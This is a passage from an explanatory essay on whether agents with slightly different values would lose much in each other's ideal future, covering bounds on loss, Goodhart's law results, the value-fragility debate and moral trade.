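The fraction of value lost can also grow with scale. Some views add up good and bad things separately and limit how much each total can matter. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider a civilisation that fills the accessible universe with good things but devotes a tiny share of its resources to bad ones. The good things are near their limit, so more of them would add little value. But across so many stars, that tiny share could amount to a whole star system of bad things, which might remove more than half of the achievable value. On such a view, two people who disagree only about whether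 a very rare practice is bad could have little at stake in a small world but a great deal in a large one.

### A limit on what either agent can lose

Lena and Karim's losses are small because they never disagree much about the value of any world. The same is true for any two value systems that are uniformly close in this way.

Let L(o) and K(o) be the values Lena and Karim assign to an outcome o. Suppose that, on a common scale, these values differ by at most ε for every available outcome. Let x be Lena's favourite available outcome and y be Karim's.

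1. K(x) is at least L(x) − ε, because they agree about x to within ε.
2. L(x) is at least L(y), because x is Lena's favourite.
3. L(y) is at least K(y) − ε, because they agree about y to within ε.
4. Therefore K(x) is at least K(y) − 2ε.

So if Lena decides, Karim loses at most 2ε. It makes no difference how many outcomes there are or how thoroughly she searches them.

The loss can be as large as 2ε, so no smaller limit would always hold. For the judges whose marks never differ by more than half a point, ε is 0.5. Suppose the first judge gives a lemon cake and a chocolate cake 90 points each and picks the lemon cake as the winner. The second judge gives the lemon cake 89.5 and the chocolate cake 90.5, so she thinks the winner is a full point worse than the other cake, which is a loss of 2ε.

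The same reasoning shows that the two agents' losses can't add up to more than 2ε. Karim's loss in Lena's favourite outcome plus her loss in his is K(y) − K(x) + L(x) − L(y). This equals the difference between their values for x plus the difference between their values for y, and neither difference can be more than ε. In the example of the calm and adventurous lives, ε is 0.002N and each agent loses 0.002N when the other decides, so the losses add up to exactly 2ε. When Agents 1 and 2, who valued A at 1.000 and 1.001 units of B, disagreed about the minister's offer of 1,000 units of A, neither could lose more than one unit of B.

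The proof requires a common scale, and there is no agreed way to choose one. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare several ways of putting rival moral views on such a scale, such as treating the gap between extinction and the best future as equally large on every view. They find that the choice of method can change which option is best for someone unsure which view is correct.

The zero and unit of Lena's scale are arbitrary, so we can change either without affecting her choices. If some such change brings her numbers within ε of Karim's for every outcome, he can lose at most 2ε on his own scale. This limit is useful only if ε is small compared with what is at stake. If his values run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.5, the limit is 1, which is the most he could lose anyway.

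### Broad and narrow peaks

Value systems can be close in description without being uniformly close. Suppose lives vary in novelty on a scale from 0 to 1. Lena's ideal is 0.5 and Karim's is 0.6. Each of them values a life at exp(−(d/s)²), where d is its distance from their ideal and s is their tolerance for such distance. A life at the ideal is worth 1, and value falls on either side in a bell-shaped curve, which is broad if s is large and narrow if s is small.

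If Lena decides, every life will contain 0.5 units of novelty, so d is 0.1 for Karim. The table shows how much of his favourite world's value he keeps.

| Tolerance (s) | Share of value Karim keeps |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99% |
| 0.3 | 89% |
| 0.1 | 37% |
| 0.05 | 1.8% |
| 0.03 | 0.0015% |

Only the agents' shared tolerance changes from row to row. Their descriptions of an ideal life always differ by 0.1, and the formula is otherwise the same for both. When the tolerance is 1, Karim should accept at most a 1% risk of extinction to get his own world rather than Lena's. When it is 0.03, he should prefer a 1 in 60,000 chance of his own world, with extinction otherwise, to the certainty of hers. The number of lives again cancels out.

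With a tolerance of 1, the largest difference between Lena's and Karim's values for any life, ε, is about 0.086. The general result limits his loss to 0.17, but he loses only 0.01 because a broad peak is almost flat near the top. With a tolerance of 0.03, she gives her ideal life a value of 1 and he gives it almost 0, so ε is nearly 1 and the general result doesn't limit his loss.

So to work out how much anyone would lose, we need to know both how close the two ideals are and how fast value falls as outcomes move away from each one. The formula doesn't show whether that fall is fast or slow for human values.

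### Agreement on almost every case

Two people who agree on familiar cases may have even less protection against a large loss. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) examines whether training could make an AI's values similar enough to ours for us to let it optimise the world, but its mathematics applies to any two value functions.

In one example, a railway junction has two switches, so there are four ways to set them. People value the settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where the last makes two trains crash. A second value function gives the first three settings the same values but gives the crash a value of 1. Comparing the two functions on the first three settings would show no difference, but an agent that maximised the second would choose the crash. With twenty switches there would be over a million settings, and a disagreement about one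 of them could still cause a large loss.

Cross and colleagues prove a similar result for worlds that can vary continuously, where each state might record the positions of a fixed number of atoms in a box. They consider continuous value functions that range from 0 to 1. A test checks whether a second function stays within a set distance of the first on a set share of sampled states. However strict the test, some function will pass it and still have its highest value at a state the first function ranks lowest. They construct one by adding a spike to the first function that rises to 1 at its worst state. The spike can be so thin that sampling will almost never find it, but an agent who optimises the second function hard enough will reach it.

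The result shows that such functions exist, but not that they are likely. Cross and colleagues admit that their spike isn't a natural set of values, and they expect the most natural functions that pass a strict test to match human values well. Estimating the probability of a disaster would require a prior probability for each value function. They mention the assumption that simpler functions are more likely, but under that assumption we can make a disaster as probable or improbable as we like by choosing which programming language we use to measure simplicity.

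A large loss is also possible when two agents care about all the same things. Cross and colleagues imagine a restaurant manager who cares, as the owners do, about how many meals the restaurant serves and how satisfied the customers are. A fixed budget forces a trade-off between the two. An outcome is efficient if improving either one would make the other worse. The paper proves that every efficient outcome is the favourite under some way of valuing both goods, including the outcome where the restaurant serves as many meals as possible and the customers are not satisfied at all.

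But this covers every possible way of trading one good for another, including ways very unlike the owners'. The loss from a particular difference in values depends on which combinations of goods are possible. Suppose one person values a world at 2P + Q, where P and Q are amounts of two goods, and another values it at P + 2Q. If a fixed total is divided between P and Q, the second person will choose only Q, and the first will get half the value they could have had. Suppose instead that each extra unit of one good requires giving up more of the other than the last did, and that the possible combinations lie on the curve P² + Q² = 1. The second person will then choose some of each, and the first will get 80% of the value they could have had. Lena and Karim differ much less than these two people do. Both weigh calm and adventurous lives almost equally, so neither can lose much, even though each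 would choose only one kind.

### Choosing the best of a million options

We can also measure how similar two people's values are by the correlation between their scores for a range of options. Suppose Lena and Karim each score a million options. Their scores have a correlation of 0.99 and are jointly normal, meaning that each set follows a bell curve and so does any weighted sum of the two. We measure both sets in standard deviations from the average. If Karim chose, he would pick an option about 4.86 standard deviations above average by his own scores.

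If Lena chooses, she will pick an option about 4.86 standard deviations above average by her scores. For jointly normal scores, Karim's expected score for any option is 0.99 times hers. So he can expect her pick to score about 4.81 by his scores, which gives him 99% of the gain over a random pick that he could expect from choosing himself. With a billion options, the best scores would be higher, but he would still get 99% of the gain on average.

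The mathematics comes from work on Goodhart's law, the saying that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study what happens to a goal when someone selects options by a measure equal to the goal plus some discrepancy. If the goal and the discrepancy are jointly normal, and the goal varies more than the discrepancy, then the average value of the goal rises in proportion to the measure as selection becomes stricter. The ratio is the covariance of the goal and the measure divided by the variance of the measure. Here, Lena's scores are the measure and Karim's are the goal. Both have a variance of 1, so the ratio equals the correlation, 0.99.

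Majka and El-Mhamdi also show that the correlation among the selected options falls to zero as selection becomes stricter. Lena gives the very best options nearly the same score, so her scores become a poor guide to which of them Karim would prefer. This does Karim little harm, despite its resemblance to the breakdown that Carlsmith describes, because almost all of those options are excellent by his scores too. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this a benign form of Goodhart's law.

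### When a few differences are very large

A correlation of 0.99 doesn't by itself rule out a large loss, because two agents can still disagree hugely about a few options. Suppose that Lena and Karim give the same scores to all but one of the million options. She scores the remaining option, which we pick at random, ten standard deviations higher than he does. Their scores then have a correlation of about 0.99995, but Lena will almost certainly choose that option. Since we picked it at random, Karim's expected gain is zero.

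Disagreements like this are more likely if the differences between two people's scores have a heavy tail. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding a high value falls more slowly than any exponential curve as the value rises. Wealth has a heavy tail, so if two people's fortunes add up to a billion dollars, one of them probably has nearly all of it. Two people whose heights add up to four metres are probably both very tall, because human height has a light tail.

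Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that heavy-tailed differences can remove the whole benefit of selection. Let V be Karim's value for an option and X be the amount by which Lena's value exceeds it, so that she values the option at X + V. Their theorem has four conditions:

- X and V are independent.
- V has a finite average.
- X is subexponential, which roughly means that when the sum of two independent draws is very large, one of them accounts for nearly all of it.
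- X has a sufficiently heavier tail than V. For some number p greater than 1, t^p times the probability that V exceeds t, divided by the probability that X exceeds t, approaches zero as t grows.

If Lena considers only options that she values at t or more, then as t rises, the average of V among those options falls back to its average among all options. Karim then does no better than if Lena had chosen at random.

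To prove this, Kwa and colleagues look at how selection changes the probability of each possible value of V. An option with V = v passes Lena's test only if X is at least t − v. They divide the possible values into four ranges:

1. If v is small compared with t, X is almost as likely to exceed t as to exceed t − v. All such values of v therefore have nearly the same chance of passing, and selection leaves their relative frequencies almost unchanged.
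2. If v is very low, X has to be even larger than t. Such options were rare to begin with, and they contribute little to the average.
3. If v is moderately high, X must also be moderately high. With heavy tails, this combination is much less likely than a single extreme value of X.
4. If v is close to t, the option needs little help from X. But V has a much lighter tail, so this is far rarer than an extreme value of X.

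Nearly all the options that pass are therefore in the first range, where V is distributed almost as it was before Lena chose.

In the opposite case, where X and V are independent, V has no upper limit and X has a light enough tail, Kwa and colleagues prove that the average of V rises without limit as t rises. If V has the heavier tail by a similar margin, we can swap X and V in the first theorem, and nearly all the benefit of selection goes to Karim. So heavy tails harm him when they are in the differences between his values and Lena's, not when they are in the values they share.

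A high correlation does not guarantee a small loss. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) consider differences that follow a power law, a heavy-tailed distribution, with a thicker tail than the goal's. They estimate that selecting more narrowly than about the top 14% of options can then be counter-productive, even if the correlation is 0.99, and that selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995. If the scores were instead jointly normal with a correlation of 0.99, Lena could choose the best of a million options and Karim would still get 99% of the possible gain.

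These results assume that the differences are independent of Karim's values, which may not be true of real people. Kwa and colleagues show that a light tail isn't enough without independence. In their example, V has a standard normal distribution. Lena and Karim agree exactly about every option for which V is below −1 or above 1. In between, X is normal with an average of zero and a wider spread than V. Almost every option that Lena values extremely highly then comes from the middle band, so Karim's average value can't rise above 1 however strictly she selects. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but it should be 1, because options at the top of the band need the least help from X.)

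Selection can even leave Karim worse off than a random choice would. Majka and El-Mhamdi describe a case in which the goal is never negative, the discrepancy has a heavy tail, and the largest discrepancies tend to occur where the goal is low. As selection becomes stricter, the average value of the goal falls towards zero, its lowest possible value.

### Closeness at the outcomes people choose

Of the kinds of closeness considered here, only uniform closeness guarantees a small loss without further assumptions. If we express ε as a fraction of what is at stake, the guarantee limits the proportional loss. On a scale from extinction to the best feasible future, a loss of 2ε could be less than 1% and still represent millions of galaxies.

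Uniform closeness also explains why heavy tails are sometimes harmless. If two people's values never differ by more than ε, selection cannot produce an extreme difference between them. *When is Unlimited Optimization Catastrophic?* (2026), Cross's summary of the research, notes that requiring closeness at every state would rule out the worst cases. But Cross doubts that anyone could guarantee such closeness, because changing a value function at only a few states can greatly increase its largest difference from another value function.

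The proof that Karim loses at most 2ε compares his values with Lena's at only two outcomes, her favourite and his, so he doesn't need their values to be uniformly close. Similarly, two cake judges could disagree wildly about burnt cakes without either caring much which of them chose the winner. If Lena and Karim already know which worlds they would choose, they can compare their values for those two worlds. They need some other reason to think they would agree if neither has yet imagined the best world by their own values.

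## Would the best future by one person's values be nearly worthless by another's?

How much Lena and Karim would lose in each other's ideal futures depends on what human values are like, which they can't work out from mathematics alone. Yudkowsky claimed in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that any future not shaped by values inherited in detail from ours "will contain almost nothing of worth".

### Losing a single component

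Yudkowsky hopes for a future full of strange beings whose pleasures he can't imagine. But he thinks such a future will be wonderful only if someone who wants it to be wonderful helps to create it, and that most possible minds wouldn't want this.

He supports the claim with examples of minds that lack one human value. The first has almost all our values but never gets bored. If it controlled the future, it would find one excellent experience and repeat it until the end of time. Another mind wants the feelings that people enjoy but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything real. It would feel that it had made a discovery, found love or helped a friend, without having done any of these things. A third cares about real discoveries but not about conscious experience, so nobody would be there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky isn't sure that this last kind is possible.

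In each case he thinks a single omission would make the future nearly worthless, though he adds that not every omission would. In *In Praise of Boredom*, he names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as qualities without which the future would lose most of its expected value. He also says we might want to be friends with aliens who had evolved just those qualities, which suggests he doesn't expect every difference in values to be a disaster.

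Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, objects that these are a special kind of small difference, because each example sets a component of value to zero. A missing nose makes a face look inhuman, but it doesn't follow that a slightly longer nose would. She can't think of a small change to human values that would clearly be catastrophic. For example, would it be a disaster if someone had a slightly different concept of justice, or valued satisfaction a little more relative to joy?

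Grace raised the same doubt in an earlier post, *but exactly how complex and fragile*. She suggested that a future shaped by slightly wrong values might still seem like a "wondrous utopia" to us, even if we could have designed a better one by thinking for thousands of years. She treated this as an empirical question about the size of different effects.

Grace's comparison with faces comes from machine learning, where programs trained on photographs learn to draw convincing faces. One reply is that these programs draw typical faces, and if we searched for the picture that a program scored as most face-like, we might get something that didn't look like a face. Similarly, someone whose values differ slightly from ours might do well by our standards in ordinary choices but badly when aiming for the best possible future.

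Grace also points out that people may still have somewhat different values after reflection. "Human values" would then be a range rather than a single set of values. If an AI's values fell within that range, letting it shape the future would be no worse for you, on average, than letting another person do so. But that is reassuring only if you would be content with the future another person would choose.

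### From other minds to other people

Carlsmith asks why the argument for value fragility should apply only to non-human minds. The argument is that agents with similar values can favour different outcomes when they search a very large range of options, and it doesn't require any minimum difference between their values. If it works for a human and an AI with slightly mistaken values, it should also work for two humans. People have similar bodies, genes and upbringings, but Carlsmith points out that nobody has shown these similarities are enough to prevent such divergence.

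Some of Yudkowsky's imaginary minds resemble real people. Carlsmith has friends who would be happy with endlessly repeated bliss, or with pleasant experiences that had no connection to reality. If they still felt this way after reflection, Yudkowsky would have to regard their ideal futures as nearly worthless. This partly answers Grace, because although a program that learns values from many examples is unlikely to leave out a whole component, people who adopt a theory of what matters often leave one out deliberately.

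AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values* (2024) describes a utilitarian and a Christian who both work to reduce poverty today. With much more power, the utilitarian might replace humanity with systems that produce pleasure efficiently, and the Christian might devote most resources to glorifying God. Each might consider the other's future a radical loss. The blogger Scott Alexander compares moral theories to San Francisco area train lines that share a track for part of their route. Passengers travelling only on the shared stretch don't need to care which line they take, but the lines later split, with one going to Richmond and another to Warm Springs. He suggests that moral theories agree about theft and charity because people developed all of them to fit the same familiar cases.

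The utilitarian and the Christian may agree on familiar cases, but their values otherwise differ greatly. Carlsmith describes a more similar pair: a classical utilitarian, who wants as much pleasure as possible after subtracting pain, and a negative utilitarian, who wants as little suffering as possible and gives pleasure no weight. The two may think in similar ways and read the same blogs, but with unlimited power the classical utilitarian would fill the universe with bliss and the negative utilitarian would leave it empty.

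An empty universe has no value by classical standards, so if the negative utilitarian decided, the classical utilitarian would get nothing they value. But a universe of perfect bliss contains no suffering, so by negative utilitarian standards it is as good as an empty one. Grace's objection also applies to this pair, because the negative utilitarian gives zero weight to pleasure, which the classical utilitarian values. If the negative utilitarian gave pleasure even a hundredth of the weight of suffering, and bliss without suffering were possible, both would choose to fill the universe with bliss.

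Carlsmith also imagines classical utilitarians with slightly different conceptions of the ideal pleasure. One wants to fill the universe with "hedonium-1", matter arranged to produce her ideal pleasure, and another wants to fill it with "hedonium-2". He asks whether each would see the other as no better than a paperclip maximiser. Yudkowsky has claimed that if we began to change an exact, 1,000-byte description of worthwhile happiness, the value of the resulting future would fall rapidly.

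This is a better example of a small difference, but it assumes what needs to be shown. If each utilitarian thinks the other's hedonium is 99% as good as her own, each will lose only 1% when the other decides. Either would lose nearly everything only if a slight change in a pleasure made it almost worthless, and familiar pleasures don't seem like that. The danger is greater if they disagree about which physical processes are conscious, since the first utilitarian might think hedonium-2 isn't conscious. Idealised agents would know which processes are conscious if there is a fact about it. But if what counts as consciousness is partly a matter of choice, they could know all the facts and still choose differently.

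A single person's values can change slightly too. Someone might read a book, watch a documentary or fall in love, and afterwards care about slightly different things without having learned a good reason to. If every difference in values is disastrous, this person's new ideal future would be nearly worthless by their old values. You could then trust nobody with the future except yourself as you are at this moment. Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion or attribute it to Yudkowsky. But he thinks people need a way to avoid it if they believe value is fragile, expect someone to optimise the future intensely and doubt that reflection makes people's values converge.

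Two objections to this argument rely on our experience of ordinary life, where nobody optimises the whole future. The first is that the conclusion is implausible, since hardly anyone believes that watching a documentary could make them lose almost everything they care about. The second comes from a commenter on Carlsmith's essay, who argued that if adding powerful agents with different values made things worse for us, ordinary population growth would be bad for us too, and it doesn't seem to be. But if people's values diverge only at extremes, we would expect the differences to be harmless in ordinary life.

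### Values that survive someone else's optimum

Carlsmith expects a great many people would create futures much better than one full of paperclips. When he tries to picture what various people would want after reflection, he wouldn't be surprised if their ideal futures were very good by his own standards. He admits the picture is hazy, but he describes several kinds of values for which the fragility claim is false.

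Some values are satiable, meaning that a small amount of resources can satisfy them almost completely. Carlsmith compares wanting at least one paperclip with wanting as many paperclips as possible. An agent with the first aim would be content in the ideal future of an agent with the second, but a world with only one paperclip would badly disappoint the maximiser. So whether one agent's ideal future is nearly worthless to the other can depend on whose ideal it is.

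People who care mainly about avoiding harm also have less to fear. If the argument for fragility is right, a future optimised by someone else will be about as good by your standards as a random arrangement of matter. Most people would consider that worthless, but if all you want is for nobody to suffer, a universe of rocks or staples is close to ideal. This is why the negative utilitarian could accept so many other people's futures.

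People may also care about how well things go by each other's standards. Suppose Lena controls all the resources in the reachable universe and sets aside one ten-thousandth of them for whatever Karim wants. If his values are linear, he gets 0.01% of the value he could have had. If his values are satiable, and a share r of the resources is worth r/(r + 0.000001) to him, he gets 99% of it.

But Lena's concern for Karim might be too weak to affect what she does. Someone can wish every ant well and still always put other priorities first. She also needs to know what Karim wants and give him that, rather than something she thinks is better.

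Many people mostly want good things for themselves, their families and their communities. Vera might do badly in a future designed for Otto, even though each of them wants "my own welfare". Perhaps such wants would disappear after reflection, or would take so few resources to satisfy that impartial values would determine how the rest were used. Carlsmith regards both as convenient empirical hypotheses that need evidence.

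### How good is a future that only seems wonderful?

Moorhouse and MacAskill ask how much value we could lose in a future that would seem wonderful to almost everyone. They describe a "common-sense utopia" with a hundred billion people alive at any time, all extremely happy and free to live almost as they like. There is no war, nature has recovered, and animals and digital minds hardly suffer.

Moorhouse and MacAskill set the value of extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1. They call a future "mostly great" if it is worth more than 0.5 and a "eutopia" if it is worth more than 0.9. The common-sense utopia is therefore worth less than 0.5 to you if you would rather toss a coin between the best feasible future and extinction than have that utopia for certain. Few people would want to toss that coin. Moorhouse and MacAskill still think the common-sense utopia could easily fall short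 of mostly great, though they accept that this conclusion isn't intuitive.

One reason the best future by one person's values could be nearly worthless by another's is that it could have a serious flaw its inhabitants wouldn't notice. For example, it might contain far too few people, or far too many. On the total view in population ethics, the value of a population is the sum of everyone's welfare. On a critical-level view, a life adds value only if its welfare is above some positive level, and reduces value if its welfare is below that level.

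Suppose the critical level is 10, and the available resources could support either 1,000 lives with a welfare of 8 or 50 lives with a welfare of 100.

| View | 1,000 lives at 8 | 50 lives at 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Total view | 8,000 | 5,000 |
| Critical level of 10 | −2,000 | 4,500 |

Someone who holds the total view would choose the larger population, which someone with the critical-level view would consider worse than extinction. If the second person decided instead, the outcome would still be worth 5,000 to the first, out of a possible 8,000. But when a choice doesn't affect how many people exist, subtracting 10 for each life lowers the value of every option by the same amount. The two would therefore agree about all such choices, and could work together all their lives without finding out that they wanted such different futures.

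### Value as a product

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of a future may be the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, rather than their sum. Suppose there are twenty factors and a future scores 0.9 out of 1 on each. The average score is 0.9, but the product is about 0.12. If the future scored 1 on nineteen factors and 0 on the twentieth, the average would be 0.95 and the product would be 0.

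In their simplest model, the factors are independent, and each is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. With five factors, the expected value of the future is about 0.03. A future at the 99.9th percentile is worth about 0.48, and one at the 75th percentile about 0.034. Fewer than 2% of futures are at least half as good as the one at the 99.9th percentile.

If a future's value is the product of several factors, Yudkowsky and Grace could both be right. Losing one factor completely would ruin the future, as in Yudkowsky's examples, but a 10% shortfall in one factor would reduce the total value by only 10%. Many small shortfalls together could still remove most of the value. If Lena's ideal future scored 0.9 by Karim's standards on each of twenty factors, he would get about 12% of the possible value. If it scored 0.99 on each, he would get about 82%.

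It isn't clear that value is a product of separate factors, though, or how many factors there would be. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare the value of a future with personal wellbeing. A life that is going well in every way except for severe depression may be closer to an average life than to an excellent one. But other goods can make up for each other, as when close friendships compensate for a dull job. The simple model also assigns scores at random, whereas Lena, if she designed the future, would aim for a high score on every factor she recognised. Karim would therefore lose most on factors that she left out or understood differently.

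### When does only a narrow range of futures count as near-best?

Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view "fussy" if, on that view, mostly great futures would be very unlikely, say less than 1%, unless people tried more seriously than they do today to bring about the best outcomes. They call other views more "easygoing". They argue that most plausible views are fussy, including many on which value has an upper limit.

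On a view where value grows in proportion to resources, without limit, a mostly great future must use most of the resources we could ever reach. Settling the whole Milky Way would achieve only about one part in 20 billion of the possible value. People must also use those resources for something close to the best possible purpose. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that a few uses of resources are probably far better than nearly all the others.

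As evidence, they cite a survey in which over half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. They also quote Bertrand Russell, who wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, though they suspect he was exaggerating. Such reports suggest that the best experiences may be much better than good ones, but we can't tell from them whether two people with similar values would disagree about which experiences are best.

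Someone with linear values would give up a guaranteed common-sense utopia, confined to our solar system, for a gamble with a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and extinction otherwise. Many people find this fanatical and think that value must have an upper limit. But the limit might apply to the value of the whole universe, which probably contains many other civilisations. Humanity could then change the total only very slightly, and a small enough section of a smooth curve is almost a straight line, so a view with such a limit would be linear in practice.

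The limit might instead apply to the difference that humanity makes. If the limit is low enough, a civilisation could get close to it without using every galaxy in the best possible way. Whether it does depends on how the view combines good and bad things. If the view limits the total good and the total bad separately, a tiny share of bad things in a very large civilisation can outweigh most of the good. If it subtracts the bad from the good before applying the limit, the view is probably easygoing.

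Moorhouse and MacAskill find this last kind of view implausible. On such a view, a future with a million galaxies of good things and a million galaxies of bad things that exactly cancel out would be no better than extinction, but adding one common-sense utopia around a single star could make it mostly great.

The table summarises their analysis and adds what someone with each view would need from another person's ideal future.

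| View | Is it fussy? | What its holder needs from another person's ideal future |
|---|---|---|
| Value is linear and has no limit | Yes | Most resources go to something nearly as good as the holder's favourite use |
| The value of the whole universe has a limit | Yes, because it is nearly linear in practice | The same |
| Humanity's contribution has a low limit, with good and bad things limited separately | Yes | Almost nothing that the holder considers bad |
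| Humanity's contribution has a low limit, applied after subtracting the bad from the good | Probably not | Enough good things left over after the subtraction |

A person with a fussy view won't necessarily lose much in someone else's ideal future, because someone with similar aims may easily reach a future that is very unlikely to arise by accident. Moorhouse and MacAskill define fussiness by how a view rates the futures that would arise if people didn't try harder to reach the best outcomes. Lena and Karim, who disagreed about calm and adventurous lives, both had linear values, so both would count most of those futures as poor. But each would get 99.6% of the possible value if the other decided, because both would fill the universe with happy lives.

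### What is left once selfish wants are met

Some people in online discussions of these arguments are much more hopeful. One commenter predicts that, given the resources of the reachable universe, he would satisfy his selfish desires almost immediately and leave the rest for the welfare of other minds. He thinks that reflection starting from his values alone would lead to the same final answers as reflection starting from everybody's, partly because he would want to take everybody else into account. Differences in taste, such as preferring chocolate or vanilla ice cream, wouldn't matter because people could still live in different ways.

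The commenter also doubts that we can learn much from examples like the utilitarian and the Christian. The ideal Catholic and utilitarian worlds may be very different, but he thinks Catholicism rests on false beliefs that a Catholic would give up after reflection. If he's right, we can't predict what idealised people would want by taking their present theories to extremes. That doesn't settle whether reflection would bring people's values together, and another commenter in the same discussion denied that it would lead to any single result.

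Mutual approval requires less than convergence, since Ines and Tomas could rank the two towns differently as long as each thought the other's favourite was nearly as good. But for futures unlike anything people have experienced, nobody has measured how quickly value falls, by a person's own standards, as a future moves away from that person's ideal. It's also unknown whether, after reflection, people would differ mainly in how much weight they gave to shared goods or in which goods they counted at all.

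The prediction about selfish wants is untested too. It's plausible for food, health and comfort, since a person can eat only so much, for example. It's less plausible for status, because no amount of resources would let everyone outrank everyone else. Some people might also want to live for as long as physically possible, which could take a lot of resources.

We also don't know whether anyone would optimise the future as intensely as the argument assumes. Carlsmith observes that people now live together partly by preventing one another from gaining unlimited power, so they rarely have to find out what anyone would do with it.

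Suppose, though, that one person does get to decide, and that 1% of all resources is enough to satisfy everybody's selfish wants. That person would then use the other 99% according to their impartial values. Someone who cared almost entirely about their own life and the people close to them would lose very little, whatever happened to the distant galaxies. But for someone with linear, impartial values, nearly all the value at stake would lie in those galaxies. This person could live happily among friends and still think that most of the universe had been wasted.

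## Can agents with slightly different values settle the difference by trade?

If Lena and Karim each control half of the resources, neither has to live in a future that the other designed alone. They can each use their own half independently, or they can make a deal that both prefer. A deal doesn't require either to persuade the other, which is useful if they are idealised agents with no arguments left to try.

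In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) calls a trade moral if differences between the parties' moral views make it possible. In his first example, Victoria is a vegetarian who wants to reduce animal suffering, and Paul gives 10% of his income to fight global poverty. Paul doesn't think animals matter morally, and Victoria cares about poverty, but less than she cares about animals. They agree that he will give up meat and she will give 1% of her income to fight poverty. Each makes a small sacrifice in return for something they value much more.

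People who directly oppose each other can trade too. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun control charity. Since the two gifts would roughly cancel out, they agree to give the whole $2,000 to Oxfam, which they both support. The deal can still be worthwhile if they disagree somewhat about the facts. If each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other side's, each is giving up the equivalent of $500 for their cause, but they should still accept if they think a dollar for Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar for their own campaigners.

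Ines and Tomas can also trade, even though their values are almost the same. Suppose they are planning two towns. Ines counts a unit of equality as worth 1.2 units of welfare, and Tomas counts it as worth 1. In each town, the equal plan provides 100 more units of equality than the richer plan, but it provides 105 fewer units of welfare in the first town and 115 fewer in the second.

| | How much Ines prefers the equal plan | How much Tomas prefers the richer plan |
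|---|---|---|
| First town | 15 | 5 |
| Second town | 5 | 15 |

If Ines and Tomas toss a coin over each town, each can expect to win 10 of the 20 units they have at stake. If Ines plans the first town and Tomas the second, each wins 15. The gain from trading depends on how much their values differ. If Ines counted a unit of equality as worth 1.002 units of welfare, they would disagree only about equal plans that reduce welfare by between 100 and 100.2 units, and neither could gain more than 0.1 units from such a trade.

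Tomas and Ines have only one town to plan, so they can't trade one decision for another. For such cases Ord suggests a lottery or a side payment. For example, Tomas could plan the town and, in return, give some of his usual charitable donations to a cause that Ines chooses.

### Dividing resources and combining aims

Suppose Lena and Karim have linear values, and each spends half of the resources on their own favourite use. If each thinks the other's favourite use is worth a fraction v of their own, each gets (1 + v)/2 of the value they would get if all the resources went to their own favourite use.

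When one agent valued calm lives at 0.501 and adventurous lives at 0.499, and the other did the reverse, v was about 0.996, so an even split gives each 99.8% of the value of having everything their own way. If each considers the other's ideal worthless, v is 0 and an even split gives each 50%. With linear values, this is no better on average than tossing a coin for everything, although it removes the risk of getting nothing.

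Both agents could do better by using the resources for something that scores highly by both standards. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this a hybrid good in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*. For example, someone who cares only about bliss and someone who cares mainly about wisdom might agree to create a society of very blissful and very wise people. If each agent considers the hybrid 90% as good as its own ideal, producing it everywhere gives each 90% of the value it would get if all the resources went to that ideal, even if each considers the other's ideal worthless.

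A hybrid is better than an even split only if it is worth more than (1 + v)/2 to both parties. In the example of calm and adventurous lives, it would have to be worth more than 99.8%, so there is hardly any room for improvement.

A point halfway between two ideals isn't always a good compromise. Lena's ideal level of novelty in a life was 0.5 and Karim's was 0.6. Each valued a life less the further its novelty was from their ideal, and their tolerance determined how quickly the value fell. They could divide the resources, or compromise by giving every life a novelty of 0.55.

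| Tolerance | Value each gets from an even split | Value each gets if every life is halfway between |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| 0.3 | 95% | 97% |
| 0.1 | 68% | 78% |
| 0.05 | 51% | 37% |
| 0.03 | 50% | 6% |

The halfway life is better for both agents if their tolerance is above about 0.064. Below that, they should divide the resources and leave each other alone.

### Why similar people may have less to trade

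MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest in the Forethought essay that people with similar views may gain less from trade than people with very different ones. For example, Annie and Bob both think worship is very important, but they worship different gods, and they agree that nobody can worship both at once. Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Annie probably has more to gain from a deal with Claudia than with Bob.

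Trade is easiest when people want different things. Some groups might care most about nearby resources, and others about getting as many galaxies as possible. Some might want things soon, while others are happy to wait or take risks. If most people want a common-sense utopia and a minority are total utilitarians, the majority could have the Milky Way and the utilitarians all the other galaxies within reach. Both groups would then get almost everything they wanted.

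Lena and Karim want the same resources for the same purpose. This matters a great deal if, like Annie and Bob, each thinks the other is wasting everything. But if each thinks the other's favourite kind of life is nearly as good as their own, they hardly need a deal.

People can also gain from a deal because they share a moral aim. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) discusses things that many people want for moral reasons, such as an end to factory farming, but want less than selfish goods. Suppose each of a hundred people values a unit of money spent on themselves at 1 and a unit spent on ending factory farming at 0.1. Acting alone, each will spend their unit on themselves. If they all agree to spend their units on ending factory farming, each will get 100 × 0.1 = 10 instead of 1.

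### What a good bargain requires

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, think trade and compromise are the most likely way to get close to the best future. They assume that some people, though perhaps only one in a million, will reach the correct moral view and want to spend most of their resources on it. For trade to work, those people need enough power to bargain, and their aims have to be compatible with other people's.

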